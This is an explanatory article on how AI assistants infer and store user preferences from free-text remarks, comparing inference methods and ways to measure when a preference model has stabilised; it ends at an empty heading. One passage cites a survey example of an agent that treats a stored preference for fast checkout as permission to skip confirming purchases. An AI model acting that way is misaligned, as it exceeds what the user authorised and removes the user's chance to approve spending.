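# How AI assistants infer a user's preferences from a few free-text statements: convergence and accuracy

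## What does an assistant infer from a user's statements, and what are convergence and validity?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini writes its answers with a large language model, a program that produces text in response to the text it receives. To fit those answers to one person, the assistant keeps and uses notes about that person, which the industry calls memory. *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes memory in three steps: one program writes notes from past conversations, another retrieves the notes relevant to the current request, and the model answers with those notes added to the request.

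Some of the notes record what the user wants, such as shorter answers, a warmer tone or no tables. People seldom state their preferences in full. They make remarks like "too long" or "less formal" as they work, and the assistant has to infer the rest. How many remarks that takes is a fairly separate question from how far anyone should trust the result.

### A running example

Suppose a user asks an assistant to draft emails and comments on each draft. The first six comments include "too long", "less formal" and "cut the background, she was in the meeting", so the assistant notes that the user prefers brief, informal emails. The seventh comment, "shorter", doesn't change the notes. But all seven drafts were to colleagues. The user wants emails to clients to be long and formal but hasn't commented on any, so the notes have stopped changing even though they are wrong for client emails.

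Each of the seven comments is a *statement*, meaning one free-text remark by a user that bears on what they want from the assistant. "What time is it in Lisbon?" is not a statement in this sense. A *preference model* is whatever the assistant uses to predict what the user would want. It can be text, a set of numerical weights or a probability distribution over possible preferences. A preference model in ordinary language, such as "brief and informal", is a *preference summary*, also called a profile.

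*Convergence*, or stability, is the point after which further statements no longer change the preference model much. If $M_n$ is the model after $n$ statements and $d$ measures the difference between two models, convergence at $N$ means that $d(M_n, M_{n+1})$ stays small for every $n \geq N$. In the example, $N$ appears to be six, but one small change, from $M_6$ to $M_7$, is weak evidence. An eighth statement about a client email could still change the model substantially.

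*Validity*, or accuracy, is how well the preference model matches what the user wants. The measured value depends on which cases the tester counts. If 70 of every 100 emails go to colleagues and 30 to clients, the summary "brief and informal" is right for 70% of them. A tester who checked it only against further emails to colleagues would score it at 100%.

*Reliability* is how far repeated measurement of the same thing gives the same result. If the program that writes the summary runs ten times on the same seven statements and returns "brief and informal" every time, it is reliable, even though it is wrong about clients each time. Reliability involves repetition on the same evidence, unlike convergence, which concerns what happens as new evidence comes in, and neither guarantees validity.

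The problem in the example is incomplete *coverage*, the share of a user's relevant preferences that their statements address. The seven statements about colleagues cover only one of the two kinds of email, and more statements about colleagues wouldn't cover the other.

### Free text compared with ratings, choices and edits

A thumbs-down on one of the drafts would have shown that something was wrong with it, but not whether the problem was length, tone, greeting or content. A choice between two drafts narrows this down only if they differ in one respect; a user who picks the shorter, friendlier draft may care about its length or its tone. An edit shows what the user changed, but if the user deletes the background paragraph, the assistant cannot tell whether they dislike background or merely thought this reader did not need it. The statement "Cut the background, she was in the meeting" makes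 the reason clear. It also suggests a limit on the preference, since a client who missed the meeting might need the paragraph. The description "brief and informal" omits that limit.

People use this freedom, at least when they are trying to teach. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), Sumers, Ho and colleagues paired 208 online participants for a game. One partner steered a robot that collected coloured shapes. The other could see what each shape was worth and wrote whatever they liked after each of ten rounds. Evaluative feedback ("good job") appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptive feedback, which names a feature ("I think Yellow is bad"), in 34%, and imperative feedback, which names what the learner should have done, in 6%. Some messages mixed the forms. The researchers then built learning programs that apply evaluative feedback to every feature of what the learner has just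 done, and descriptive feedback only to the features it names.

The teachers relied on descriptive remarks early and used more evaluative ones as the learner's score rose. If users of assistants do the same, their later remarks carry less information about particular features, which may be part of why a summary stops changing. The analogy is loose because these teachers knew the exact values and the bonus depended on the learner's score, whereas someone commenting on a draft email mostly wants to send it.

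A system that reduces a remark to a score discards most of this detail. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) orders training methods by how much of a critique they keep, from the full text to a single number.

What free text often leaves out is its scope. "Too long" might apply to this email, to emails to colleagues, to all email or to everything the assistant writes. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, give the ambiguity a formal shape. They model a speaker who chooses words so as to get the listener the best results over a *horizon* of $H$ decisions, the present one and $H-1$ future ones. The value of an utterance is then

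$$U = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right)U_{\text{future}}$$

where $U_{\text{present}}$ is the expected reward in the case at hand and $U_{\text{future}}$ the expected reward over cases the listener may meet later. With $H = 1$ only the email on the screen counts. With $H = 10$, future emails carry nine tenths of the weight. In simulations, instructions to take a particular action earned more at short horizons, and descriptions of features earned more at long ones.

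A user who says "too long" may have a short horizon, thinking only of the email on the screen, or a long one that includes future emails. If the assistant wrongly assumes a long horizon, it treats a complaint about one email as a general rule. The 2022 model can reduce this risk by inferring the horizon and the preferences together, though in a small artificial world of nine actions and six features.

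Anyone who builds or tests a memory system has to decide how widely a user's statement applies. Tan and colleagues drew on two large collections of real conversations with assistants and excluded those that consisted mainly of rewriting, polishing or summarising, reasoning that such requests usually express temporary requirements. Their filter would remove a conversation that opens with "make it less formal" and a long pasted draft. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides scope case by case when turning corrections of AI agents, such as assistants that write and run software, into lasting rules. It may apply a correction everywhere or only within one project. It does not store instructions meant for a single task, and it keeps a correction inactive while the scope is unclear, so a bare "too long" might have no lasting effect until the user said more.

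A model that is simply given the remark tends to apply it too broadly. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, describe a user much like the one above, who wants concise work emails and detailed personal ones. When they put one-sentence feedback of this kind in a model's instructions, the model also applied it where it did not belong. Training the model on synthetic examples of where the feedback should and should not apply cut this overgeneralisation by 30%. People wrote some of the feedback sentences and GPT-4 generated others. The models are now old, so the size of the effect may well have changed.

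Readers of a transcript can agree quite well on whether a summary claims too much. Tan and colleagues had a second language model check each extracted preference for factual errors and overstated scope, and two human annotators repeated the check on a sample of 200. The annotators agreed with each other 93.5% of the time. This figure measures only reliability, because both annotators read the same transcripts and could not ask the user.

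### How products on the market store preferences in 2026

The simplest store is a list of separate items. ChatGPT has had one since April 2024, but OpenAI acknowledged in *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post about its memory system, that the list relied on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember something. Gemini users can add items on a settings page or by asking in a chat, and they can edit or delete each one. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the example "Always give me vegetarian recipes". Claude now sorts what it remembers into topics and saves them during the conversation. Users can open, edit or delete any topic, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Anthropic announced the change on 25 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and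 protect sensitive topics* (2026).

ChatGPT has moved from the list of saved items towards a generated summary. A background process writes the summary from many conversations, and users don't have to ask it to remember anything. OpenAI introduced this process in April 2025 to supplement the saved items and built the 2026 version of memory on it. Users can read a summary page, type corrections and mark things they don't want to see again. Claude's older memory was also a generated summary, refreshed every 24 hours, and Anthropic still offers it on Enterprise plans.

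A generated summary can change without any new statement from the user. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. Anyone who measures convergence by changes in the text has to exclude such rewrites.

Users can also write standing instructions. In ChatGPT these are called custom instructions, and 9to5Google (2026) describes a similar entry, "Instructions for Gemini", below the switch that lets Gemini learn from past chats. In the running example, one line about clients would correct the summary, if the user thought to write it. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, so a user who did all client work in a separate project would show where those preferences apply, and the assistant would have less to infer.

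The remaining source is connected data. Kumari reports in *AI memory explained* that ChatGPT can draw on Gmail on some plans, Google lets users choose which of its apps Gemini may use, and Apple's assistant searches messages, emails and photos. For the email user, this source might matter more than any further remark, because the sent folder holds the long, formal letters to clients that the user's statements didn't mention. But an assistant that learns from the folder is learning from behaviour, so it has to guess at the reasons, as it does with edits.

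An assistant may use more information than users can see. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that the summary can omit details, and that the list of sources below an answer may not show every factor that shaped it. Google says that its label "Your saved info" sometimes appears by mistake. Kumari quotes Sriram Subramanya, head of Integra Software Services, who says that deeper layers, such as the numerical representations behind personalised answers, are often invisible to the user. So the text on a settings page may be only part of the preference model, and the rest could change while that text stays the same. The three companies' help pages explain the controls at length but give no figures for how many remarks a summary needs or how often it is right.

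### Stability, truth and use

There are three separate questions about an assistant's summary of a user: whether it has stopped changing, whether it is true of the user, and whether the assistant acts on it correctly. The first two concern the notes themselves. The third depends on which notes the assistant retrieves and how the model uses them.

In the running example, the summary is stable but false for clients, and the assistant follows it faithfully, so a client gets a breezy three-line email. If the user corrects the summary to "brief and informal with colleagues, long and formal with clients", it becomes true, but the client may still get the breezy email. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on invented user profiles, with a language model as judge. The models could recall every stored preference, yet they applied between 38% and 86% of those unsuited to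 the recipient. *PairPref* (2026) isolates the step of applying a preference by holding the preference and the request fixed and changing only the situation.

OpenAI's published "preference adherence" score also measures whether ChatGPT uses a preference. The score rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. In OpenAI's example, a user who has said "I'm vegetarian" later asks for meal ideas, so the preference is already known. A test of this kind cannot measure how often ChatGPT infers a preference that the user does not hold.

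When an assistant's notes give a preference the wrong scope, the error quickly affects what the assistant does. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) distinguishes stored facts, which an agent weighs as evidence, from stored preferences, which it follows as standing instructions. In the survey's example, an agent comes to treat a user's preference for fast checkout, over many conversations, as permission to skip confirming a purchase.

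A user who sees the breezy email to a client cannot tell from it whether the summary lacks the rule about clients or the assistant ignored the rule. Another statement may supply a missing rule. But if the summary already contains the rule, the same statement adds nothing to the summary, and anyone watching for convergence would count that as a further sign that it had settled.

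## How are free-text statements turned into a preference model?

How much a remark like "shorter" changes a preference model depends on the method that builds the model. Researchers have tested several methods, mostly with simulated users. Some methods store what they learn from a remark as a set of numbers, others as a phrase or a paragraph. Two of the methods below, CIPHER and POPI, learned from edits and choices, but their designs would also allow them to use remarks.

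### Regression on sentiment

Sumers and colleagues represent a user's preferences as a list of weights, one for each feature of the situation. In their robot game, the nine features were combinations of colour and shape. For emails, the features could be length, formality and background. A negative weight on length would mean the user wants shorter emails.

The program splits each message at its punctuation and sorts the pieces into evaluative, descriptive and imperative ones. The sorting determines which features a piece concerns, and the program records those features in a vector $\mathbf{f}$ whose entries add up to one. An off-the-shelf tool then gives the piece a sentiment score $\zeta$ between −30 and 30. "Not a good move" scored −10, for instance, and "I think Yellow is bad" scored −16. The regression treats the score as a weighted sum of the features plus some noise:

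$$\zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{f}^{\top} w,\ \sigma^2)$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The program starts from the assumption that every weight is near zero, with a variance of 25, and revises this after each piece. If $\mu_n$ is its best estimate of the weights after $n$ pieces and $\Sigma_n$ is its uncertainty about them, the standard update is

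$$\Sigma_{n+1}^{-1} = \Sigma_n^{-1} + \frac{\mathbf{f}\mathbf{f}^{\top}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \mu_{n+1} = \Sigma_{n+1}\left(\Sigma_n^{-1}\mu_n + \frac{\mathbf{f}\,\zeta}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The output is a posterior, meaning a best estimate for each weight together with a margin of uncertainty.

Suppose the first draft email was long, formal and full of background, and the user replies "not good", which scores −10. The remark could refer to any of the three features, so the program divides it equally among them. With the noise variance of 0.5 that Sumers and colleagues used, each weight moves to about −9.4, but its standard deviation only falls from 5 to 4.1. If the user instead says "too long", which also scores −10, the weight on length moves to −9.8 and its standard deviation drops to 0.7, while the weights on formality and background stay at zero.

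How quickly the weight converges can depend heavily on the noise variance the designer chooses. With a variance of 0.5, three more complaints about length would move the weight only from −9.8 to −9.95, so it would appear to have settled after one statement. With a variance of 25, the same complaints would give a weight of −5 after the first and −8 after the fourth. Sumers and colleagues chose 0.5 because it worked best in their game among the values they tried.

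In a test of the method, 148 people each taught one of three programs by writing free text. The plain regression scored 34.7% of the maximum, averaged over ten levels. A small neural network that predicts the weights directly from the words scored 35.0%. A "pragmatic" version of the regression scored 42.8%, close to the 44.3% of human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their score. So free text from real people is enough to teach a very simple program, at least when there are nine features and the experimenters assign the preferences.

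The pragmatic version adds two assumptions. If a message names a feature without praise or blame, such as "pink circles", the program counts it as praise. It also lowers the weight of every feature that a message leaves out. Both assumptions suit the game but could fail badly with emails. A simple sentiment tool may well rate "too long" as neutral because it contains no obvious word of praise or blame. The pragmatic program would then infer that the user likes long emails. The neural network mishandled negative remarks about a named feature. These were rare in its training data but are probably the most common kind of remark about a draft.

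A current language model would probably score "too long" correctly. The assumption about features that a message leaves out would still do harm, because it treats them as disliked. The user in the running example has never mentioned long emails to clients, so each remark about a colleague's email would count as evidence that the user dislikes long emails to clients.

### Descriptions stored with their context

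A regression needs a list of features before it can start. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, do without the list by having a language model describe each preference in words. Their method, CIPHER, works as follows:

1. The user makes a request, and the program converts it into a vector that represents its content.
2. The program finds the $k$ past requests with the most similar vectors. Each has a short description stored with it, such as "brief, informal".
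3. If $k$ is more than one, a language model combines the descriptions into one.
4. The assistant writes a draft that follows the combined description, and the user edits it.
5. If the edit is small, the program stores the same description again for the new request. If the edit is large, a language model compares the two versions and writes a new description that explains the change.

A remark could replace the edit in step 5, and it would make the language model's job easier.

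In the running example, the store holds seven descriptions after seven emails to colleagues, most of them variants of "brief, informal". When the user asks for the first client email, the program can only retrieve descriptions from emails to colleagues, so the draft is informal. The user rewrites it extensively. The language model then describes the new preference as "formal, detailed", and the program stores this description with the client request. The old descriptions remain stored with the emails to colleagues, where they still apply.

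Gao and colleagues tested this on 200 emails from four kinds of source, with GPT-4 playing a user who wanted a different style for each. An email about a personal problem had to be informal and short, for example, while a report to a superior had to be structured and respectful. The assistant never learned which kind of email it was writing. They measured the total amount of editing in tokens, the word fragments that language models process:

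| Method | Total editing in the email task (tokens) |
|---|---|
| No learning | 31,103 |
| One description for all emails, revised every round | 26,852 |
| CIPHER, best version | 8,391 |
| Assistant given the true preference | 1,851 |

In a second task, summarising documents, the single description did worse than no learning at all (57,915 tokens against 48,269). Gao and colleagues suggest that a description pushes the assistant towards one style, so the user has to edit more when that style is wrong. If so, a description with the wrong scope can be worse than no description.

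In the email task, step 2 of CIPHER retrieved an email of the right kind only about 26% of the time, roughly what random retrieval would achieve with four kinds. Finding the right precedent therefore can't explain much of the 73% drop in editing. One possible explanation is step 5, which returns a description to the store unchanged if it leads to few edits. A vague description that the simulated user rarely objects to could gradually spread through the store and appear stable. But this would not explain why between 36% and 49% of CIPHER's email descriptions, depending on the version, were closest to the preference for the right kind of email, which is hard to reconcile with random retrieval.

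The instructions to the language model would also tend to favour common preferences over unusual ones, because step 3 calls for the most represented preferences and step 5 for a short phrase covering only those "that are widely used". Gao and colleagues found that when some descriptions contained "second-person narrative" and others just "narrative", the combined version often dropped the second person. Descriptions could also pick up irrelevant material. For summaries of movie reviews, the simulated user wanted a direct question-and-answer style. CIPHER had found the question-and-answer format by round 123, but by round 199 the description had become "Concise, Structured Q&A with Whimsical Clarity". The whimsy appears to have come from other kinds of document.

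A small test with people covered only the summarising task. Three people edited 20 summaries, some written by CIPHER and some by the assistant that had the true preference. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 76.7% of the other assistant's. The researchers had told them which preferences to apply, so the test is weak evidence of how well CIPHER would learn a person's own preferences.

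### A summary that a trained model rewrites

Unlike CIPHER, which has no way to improve the language model that writes its descriptions, *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains that model. Its summariser turns the evidence about a user into one preference summary, which an assistant receives with every request. In most of its tests the evidence was four or eight pairs of responses, labelled to show which one the user preferred, so the results are about users' choices rather than their statements.

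During training, the summariser writes eight candidate summaries for a user. The program scores each candidate $z$ on a request $x$ for which it knows the response the user preferred, $y_c$, and the one the user rejected, $y_r$:

$$\ell(z) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x, z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x, z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

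In this formula, $\pi$ is the probability the assistant's model gives to a response when it has the summary, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability without it. The constant $\beta$ sets the scale, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A summary that changes neither probability has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. A summary that favours the preferred response has a lower loss, and training makes such summaries more likely. A penalty keeps the summariser from drifting too far from the original model.

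Chen and colleagues give an example in which the untrained summariser reverses a user's preferences. The user is an invented elementary school child, and the evidence is a set of explanations of scientific topics that suit a child, each paired with one that doesn't. Before training, the summariser wrote that the user preferred formal, structured language and disliked an informal, conversational tone. After training, it wrote that responses should use "child-centric language and simple definitions".

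A language model judged whether responses written with a summary suited the invented user better than responses written without one. A score of 50% would mean the summary made no difference. For the scientific explanations, untrained summaries scored 47.4% and trained ones 63.8%. The trained summaries were also about a tenth as long, but brevity doesn't explain the gain, because untrained summaries of similar length scored 47.5%. On a set of role-playing conversations with more complex users, training raised the score from 39.4% to 55.4%. Eight pairs on assorted topics apparently contain little that a summariser can use.

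The untrained summariser had only three billion parameters, which probably exaggerates the problem. Chen and colleagues passed the summaries for the scientific explanations to eight other models. Summaries by the small untrained model averaged 55.8%, compared with 64.0% for an untrained model thirty times its size and 70.8% for the small trained one. Increasing the size alone therefore achieved slightly more than half the gain from training. Current models are much stronger than either and may seldom confuse a child with someone who likes formal prose, but subtler mistakes seem likely to persist.

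Training rewards a summary for being useful to the model that reads it, which isn't quite the same as describing the user correctly. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues alternated between training the summariser and training the assistant's model. The summaries grew from about 220 tokens to about 2,050, and scored 54.6% with the model trained alongside the summariser but only 17.0% with that model's original version. A reader who took such a summary as a plain description of the user could be badly misled.

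Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, use verbal reinforcement learning, in which feedback changes a text instead of a model's numerical parameters. Here the text is a set of instructions for rewriting a user's profile. The method starts with a finished profile and a type of task, such as predicting a user's rating. One language model rewrites the profile according to the current instructions, and another uses the rewritten profile to do the task. The program compares the results with what the users actually did and reports scores and typical failures. A third model uses this report to revise the instructions. The revisions don't always help, so after five rounds the program keeps the version of the instructions that did best on a separate group of users.

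Across 13 tasks and three models, the rewritten profiles raised scores by an average of 3.82 points and improved them in 33 of the 39 task-model combinations, using less than a quarter as much text as the originals. The users were composites that Liu and colleagues made by merging records from two existing datasets. In an audit on one of these datasets, the original profiles supported 97.5% of the claims in the rewritten ones. That figure measures agreement with the original profile, not with the user, so a mistake carried over from the original would pass the audit. The rewritten profiles also lost about a sixth of the evidence relevant to the task. For the email user, the rewrite could drop the line about clients if the instructions were based mostly on examples of emails to colleagues.

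### Free text turned into comparisons

A language model can also interpret the remarks while a statistical method builds the preference model. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to a problem in engineering and design, where someone chooses settings, runs an expensive experiment and looks at several outcomes that trade off against each other. In one of its test problems, the settings are the dimensions of a vehicle, and the outcomes are its mass and two measures of safety. The person can recognize a good compromise but can't write a formula for it.

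In each round the program tries a batch of settings, and a language model asks the person two questions. The person answers in free text. The language model then goes through pairs of outcomes, 64 of them in the main experiments, and judges from all the answers so far which of the two the person would prefer. These judgments train a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates how much the person values each possible setting and how uncertain that estimate is. The uncertainty is usually larger for settings unlike any that the program has tried. The model links values to judgments by the formula

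$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \Phi\left(\frac{g(y) - g(y')}{\sqrt{2}\,\lambda}\right)$$

where $g$ is the person's valuation, $\lambda$ is the amount of noise in the judgments and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have equal value, the probability is 50%. If their values differ by $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$, it is 84%. In the next round the program picks settings that the model expects to be good or is still unsure about.

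For the email user, the settings might be length and formality. Seven drafts make 21 pairs. If the user says "too long", the language model can mark the shorter draft as better in every pair where the lengths differ, so one remark yields up to 21 comparisons. If the user then says "less formal", the model changes some of these choices where the shorter draft is also more formal.

Kobalczyk and colleagues ran LILO for eight rounds on ten test problems. It found better settings than methods that learn from direct comparisons or exact numerical ratings, especially in the early rounds. A single free-text message per round could do better than 8 to 16 comparisons or ratings. The other methods caught up as the rounds went on, because they kept receiving exact information while LILO got less and less new information from the text.

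This exchange rate is probably too generous for real users. The same language model gave the answers and interpreted them. It had a written description of the preferences it was supposed to have, so it could explain which outcomes mattered most and how to trade them off. A busy user who types only "too long" gives the assistant far less information.

The experiments give a reason to include a statistical model. Kobalczyk and colleagues also gave a language model all the free text and results and asked it for better settings. It started well on problems where the outcomes had a familiar meaning, but it hardly improved over the rounds. Assistants that add notes to a request and leave the rest to a language model work in a broadly similar way. The preference model was also more reliable when the language model compared outcomes than when it had to score each one between 0 and 1.

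However, LILO can underestimate its uncertainty because its formula treats each judgment as a separate observation with its own noise. If the language model misinterprets one remark, it may get dozens of pairs wrong in the same direction, and the Gaussian process will treat them as independent evidence. The resulting preference estimates could be wrong but have low uncertainty.

### When a new statement contradicts the old ones

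Suppose the email user finally comments on a draft to a client, writing "this needs to be longer and more formal". How the assistant turns that comment into a preference model depends heavily on the method.

| Method | Preference model | Expresses uncertainty? | Effect of one contrary statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (Sumers and colleagues) | Weights on features chosen in advance | Yes, for each weight | Shifts the average |
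| CIPHER (Gao and colleagues) | Short descriptions, each tied to a past request | No | Depends on how many descriptions it retrieves |
| POPI (Chen and colleagues) | One summary per user | No | None until someone runs the summariser again |
| LILO (Kobalczyk and colleagues) | Estimated value of every setting | Yes, for each setting | Can reverse all earlier judgments |

Suppose four earlier complaints have put the regression's weight on length at −9.95, with a standard deviation of 0.35. The remark about the client's email scores +10 and moves the weight to −6.0. Three more remarks like it bring the weight to zero and the standard deviation down to 0.25. This result implies that the user almost certainly doesn't care about length, when in fact the user cares a lot and wants opposite things from different emails. The formula for $\Sigma$ doesn't contain the scores, so every statement about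 length reduces the standard deviation, even one that contradicts all the others.

A separate feature for the length of client emails would solve the problem, because the new remark then wouldn't change the old weight. Before the remark, the client weight would have kept its original standard deviation of 5, clearly showing that the user's statements hadn't covered clients. This is an advantage of explicit uncertainty, but it depends on someone having thought of clients when listing the features.

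CIPHER doesn't require that foresight. If it retrieves one description per request and the similarity search works, the next client email will already be long and formal. If it retrieves five, the single client description is outnumbered by four from emails to colleagues, and the instruction to keep the most represented preferences favours "brief, informal". The user would have to correct two more client emails before the client descriptions formed a majority. In the email task, retrieving five still led to less editing than retrieving one, though the results varied quite a lot between runs. Combining several descriptions probably helps cancel out misreadings, but it also slows legitimate changes.

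POPI has no update rule. Chen and colleagues assume that preferences are fairly stable and don't depend on the request, so they infer them once. Someone could run the summariser again with the new remark included, and a text summary could easily include "brief with colleagues, long with clients". But it's hard to predict whether the summariser would include one remark among eight. Liu and colleagues' method wouldn't use the remark at all, because it only rewrites an existing profile.

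LILO revises its judgments the most readily. After every round, it discards them and has the language model compare the pairs again using everything the person has said. "Forget what I said about length" could reverse the judgment on every pair at once, while no single remark could have that effect on the regression. But LILO looks for one best setting. If the language model applies the remark about clients to all emails, the emails to colleagues will become long. If it applies the remark only to the client drafts, the Gaussian process will receive contradictory judgments about the same settings and treat the contradiction as noise, unless a designer has added the recipient as an input.

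Methods that quantify their uncertainty handle scope only if someone has built it in, while methods that work in words can express almost any scope but give no probabilities. A summary could contain "probably brief", but neither CIPHER nor POPI ties "probably" to a number. The variation among repeated summaries of the same evidence would give a rough idea of the summariser's uncertainty, but it would measure only how consistent the summaries are.

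## How can one tell that a preference model has stabilised?

A preference model can look stable by one measure and unstable by another. Suppose the assistant from the running example writes a new summary after every statement. After the sixth it writes, "Likes brief, informal emails. Leave out background when the reader was in the meeting." After the seventh, which was just "shorter", it writes, "Keep it short and casual, a few sentences at most, and skip the background." Both summaries ask for short, informal emails, but the only words they share are "the" and "background".

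Suppose a tester prepares 20 emails, 14 to colleagues and six to clients, each in a shorter and a longer draft. A language model reads each summary separately and predicts which drafts the user would choose. With the first summary, it predicts the shorter draft for 19 emails and the longer one for an email to a colleague who missed the meeting. With the second, it predicts the shorter draft every time. The summary's wording has changed almost completely, but the predictions agree for 19 of the 20 emails.

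The predictions are probably the better guide because they are closer to what the assistant will do. They also show that the second summary has dropped the limit on cutting background. But six of the 19 predictions on which the summaries agree are about clients, and all six are wrong.

### Comparing the text

Counting shared words takes little computation, but it can overstate a change, as it does in the invented example, or understate one. For instance, adding "to colleagues" to "brief, informal emails" adds only two words but could reverse the prediction for every client.

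A language model can compare the meanings of two preference profiles. In *KVUse*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one to compare profiles of people who review books online. Their system writes each profile from the person's past activity and revises it three times as more activity comes in. To test whether a shortcut that saves computation altered the profiles, they produced each one with and without it. The language model graded each pair from 1 (nothing in common) to 5 (the same main preferences at the same level of detail). It gave 79.8% of 640 pairs a 5 and 14.5% a 4 (a difference in one minor detail or in emphasis). As a check, it also graded pairs of profiles from different people, which averaged 1.37, and pairs of identical profiles, which all got a 5.

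The same scale would work for the summaries after statements six and seven, though Guo and colleagues didn't use it on successive profiles. In their study, only about 74% of pairs got a 5 after the first round, even though both profiles in a pair came from the same activity. A tester who saw that figure for successive summaries might wrongly attribute the differences to new statements. A judge told to ignore minor details might well treat the lost limit on background as a minor detail.

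### Comparing predictions on a fixed set of cases

Stability is hard to measure from a user's ordinary choices, because people seldom face the same choice twice. Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, had 12 people each create three small interfaces, such as a trip planner or a study guide, then looked for cases where the same person had made the same kind of design decision twice, and found only six comparable pairs. A fixed set of test cases avoids this problem. The tester compares one model's predictions on those cases with the next model's, so the user doesn't have to answer anything.

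Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker proposed a stopping rule of this kind in 2009 for text classifiers, programs that learn to sort documents from examples labelled by people. As *Analysis of Stopping Active Learning based on Stabilizing Predictions* (2015) describes it, labelling stops once successive classifiers agree almost perfectly on a large set of unlabelled documents, three times in a row. "Almost perfectly" means a score above 0.99 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

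$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here $A_o$ is the share of cases on which the two models agree, and $A_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each model makes each prediction.

Kappa can be misleading when nearly all the predictions are the same. In the invented example, one model predicts the shorter draft 19 times and the other 20 times, so chance alone would produce 95% agreement. The models agree in exactly 95% of cases, so kappa is zero. If the tester instead puts the drafts on the left and right at random and records the same predictions as "left" or "right", chance agreement falls to about 50% and kappa rises to about 0.9. For lopsided preferences like these, the raw count and a list of the cases that changed are probably more informative.

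Twenty cases are also too few. If two models agree on 19 of 20 randomly chosen cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 75% to nearly 100%. The variance of kappa is inversely proportional to the number of cases, according to *Impact of Stop Sets on Stopping Active Learning for Text Classification* (2022), so four times as many cases would halve the typical error. But a larger set still won't reveal changes in the kinds of cases it leaves out. If all the test emails went to colleagues, for example, a change in the predictions for clients would go unnoticed.

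### Watching the posterior narrow

A method that keeps a posterior lets the tester see how uncertain each estimate is, but a narrow posterior doesn't prove that the estimate is stable. When the email user finally commented on a client's draft, that one remark moved the regression's weight on length by about eleven standard deviations.

It may be more useful to ask how much another answer could still change the model's predictions. *VISTA* (2026) infers a user's values from survey answers and estimates how much each remaining question would improve its predictions on a chosen set of target questions. It stops when the largest estimated improvement falls below a set fraction of the largest at the start. An answer can be hard to predict and still not improve these predictions. In an example from *BED-LLM* (2025), taste in ice cream varies a lot from person to person but has no bearing on taste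 in films, so asking about it would not change a posterior over film preferences. VISTA's rule is limited by the choice of target questions. If none of them concerned clients, it could stop without having learned anything about them.

Probabilities from language models also tend to be less reliable than those from a predictor trained for the task. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (2025), which covers guessing games and medical questions, therefore drops the older rule of stopping once one answer's probability passes a threshold.

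### Rerunning the summariser

A language model can write different summaries from the same statements, so successive summaries may differ partly because of noise. The tester can estimate this noise by running the summariser several times on the first seven statements. If two runs typically disagree on one of the 20 choices, the single disagreement in the invented example is no evidence that the seventh statement changed anything.

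Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, measured this kind of noise on real conversations. They took 552 segments from 15 Polish-language calls to a call centre and had three language models score each segment four times on a long list of attributes, from the number of words to the caller's mood. For each attribute they calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between segments and not from differences between runs:

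$$\text{ICC} = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B + (k-1)\,MS_W}$$

$MS_B$ measures the variation between segments, $MS_W$ the variation between runs on the same segment, and $k$ is the number of runs, here four. A value of 1 means that every run gave the same score, and Krzemińska and colleagues called anything from 0.9 upwards excellent. The results varied greatly by attribute:

| Attribute | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o audio |
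|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words in the current turn | 0.998 | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| How positive or negative the emotion is | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Personalisation measures (average) | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Change in how agitated the speaker is | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.17 |

Only 31 of 213 attributes had excellent reliability on all three models, and only nine of those 31 received nearly the same values from all three. The personalisation measures, which include signs of a user's lasting preferences, became less reliable from one version of Gemini to the next. A company that replaces the model behind its assistant could therefore change users' summaries even if the users had said nothing new. All three models are now old, and most of the attributes aren't preferences, so these figures are weak evidence of how noisy a current assistant's summaries are. They are still a reason to measure reliability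 separately for each part of a summary, since "brief" might appear every time and "warm" only every other time.

Averaging several runs reduces the noise. If a single run has a reliability of $r$, the average of $k$ runs has a reliability of

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

so four runs turn 0.5 into 0.8. Nobody can average paragraphs, but the tester can take the choice that most of the summaries predict. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) gives a rule for how many runs to make. It stops as soon as one answer is, with a set probability, the one the model gives most often. That answer can still be wrong about the user.

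### Splitting and reordering the statements

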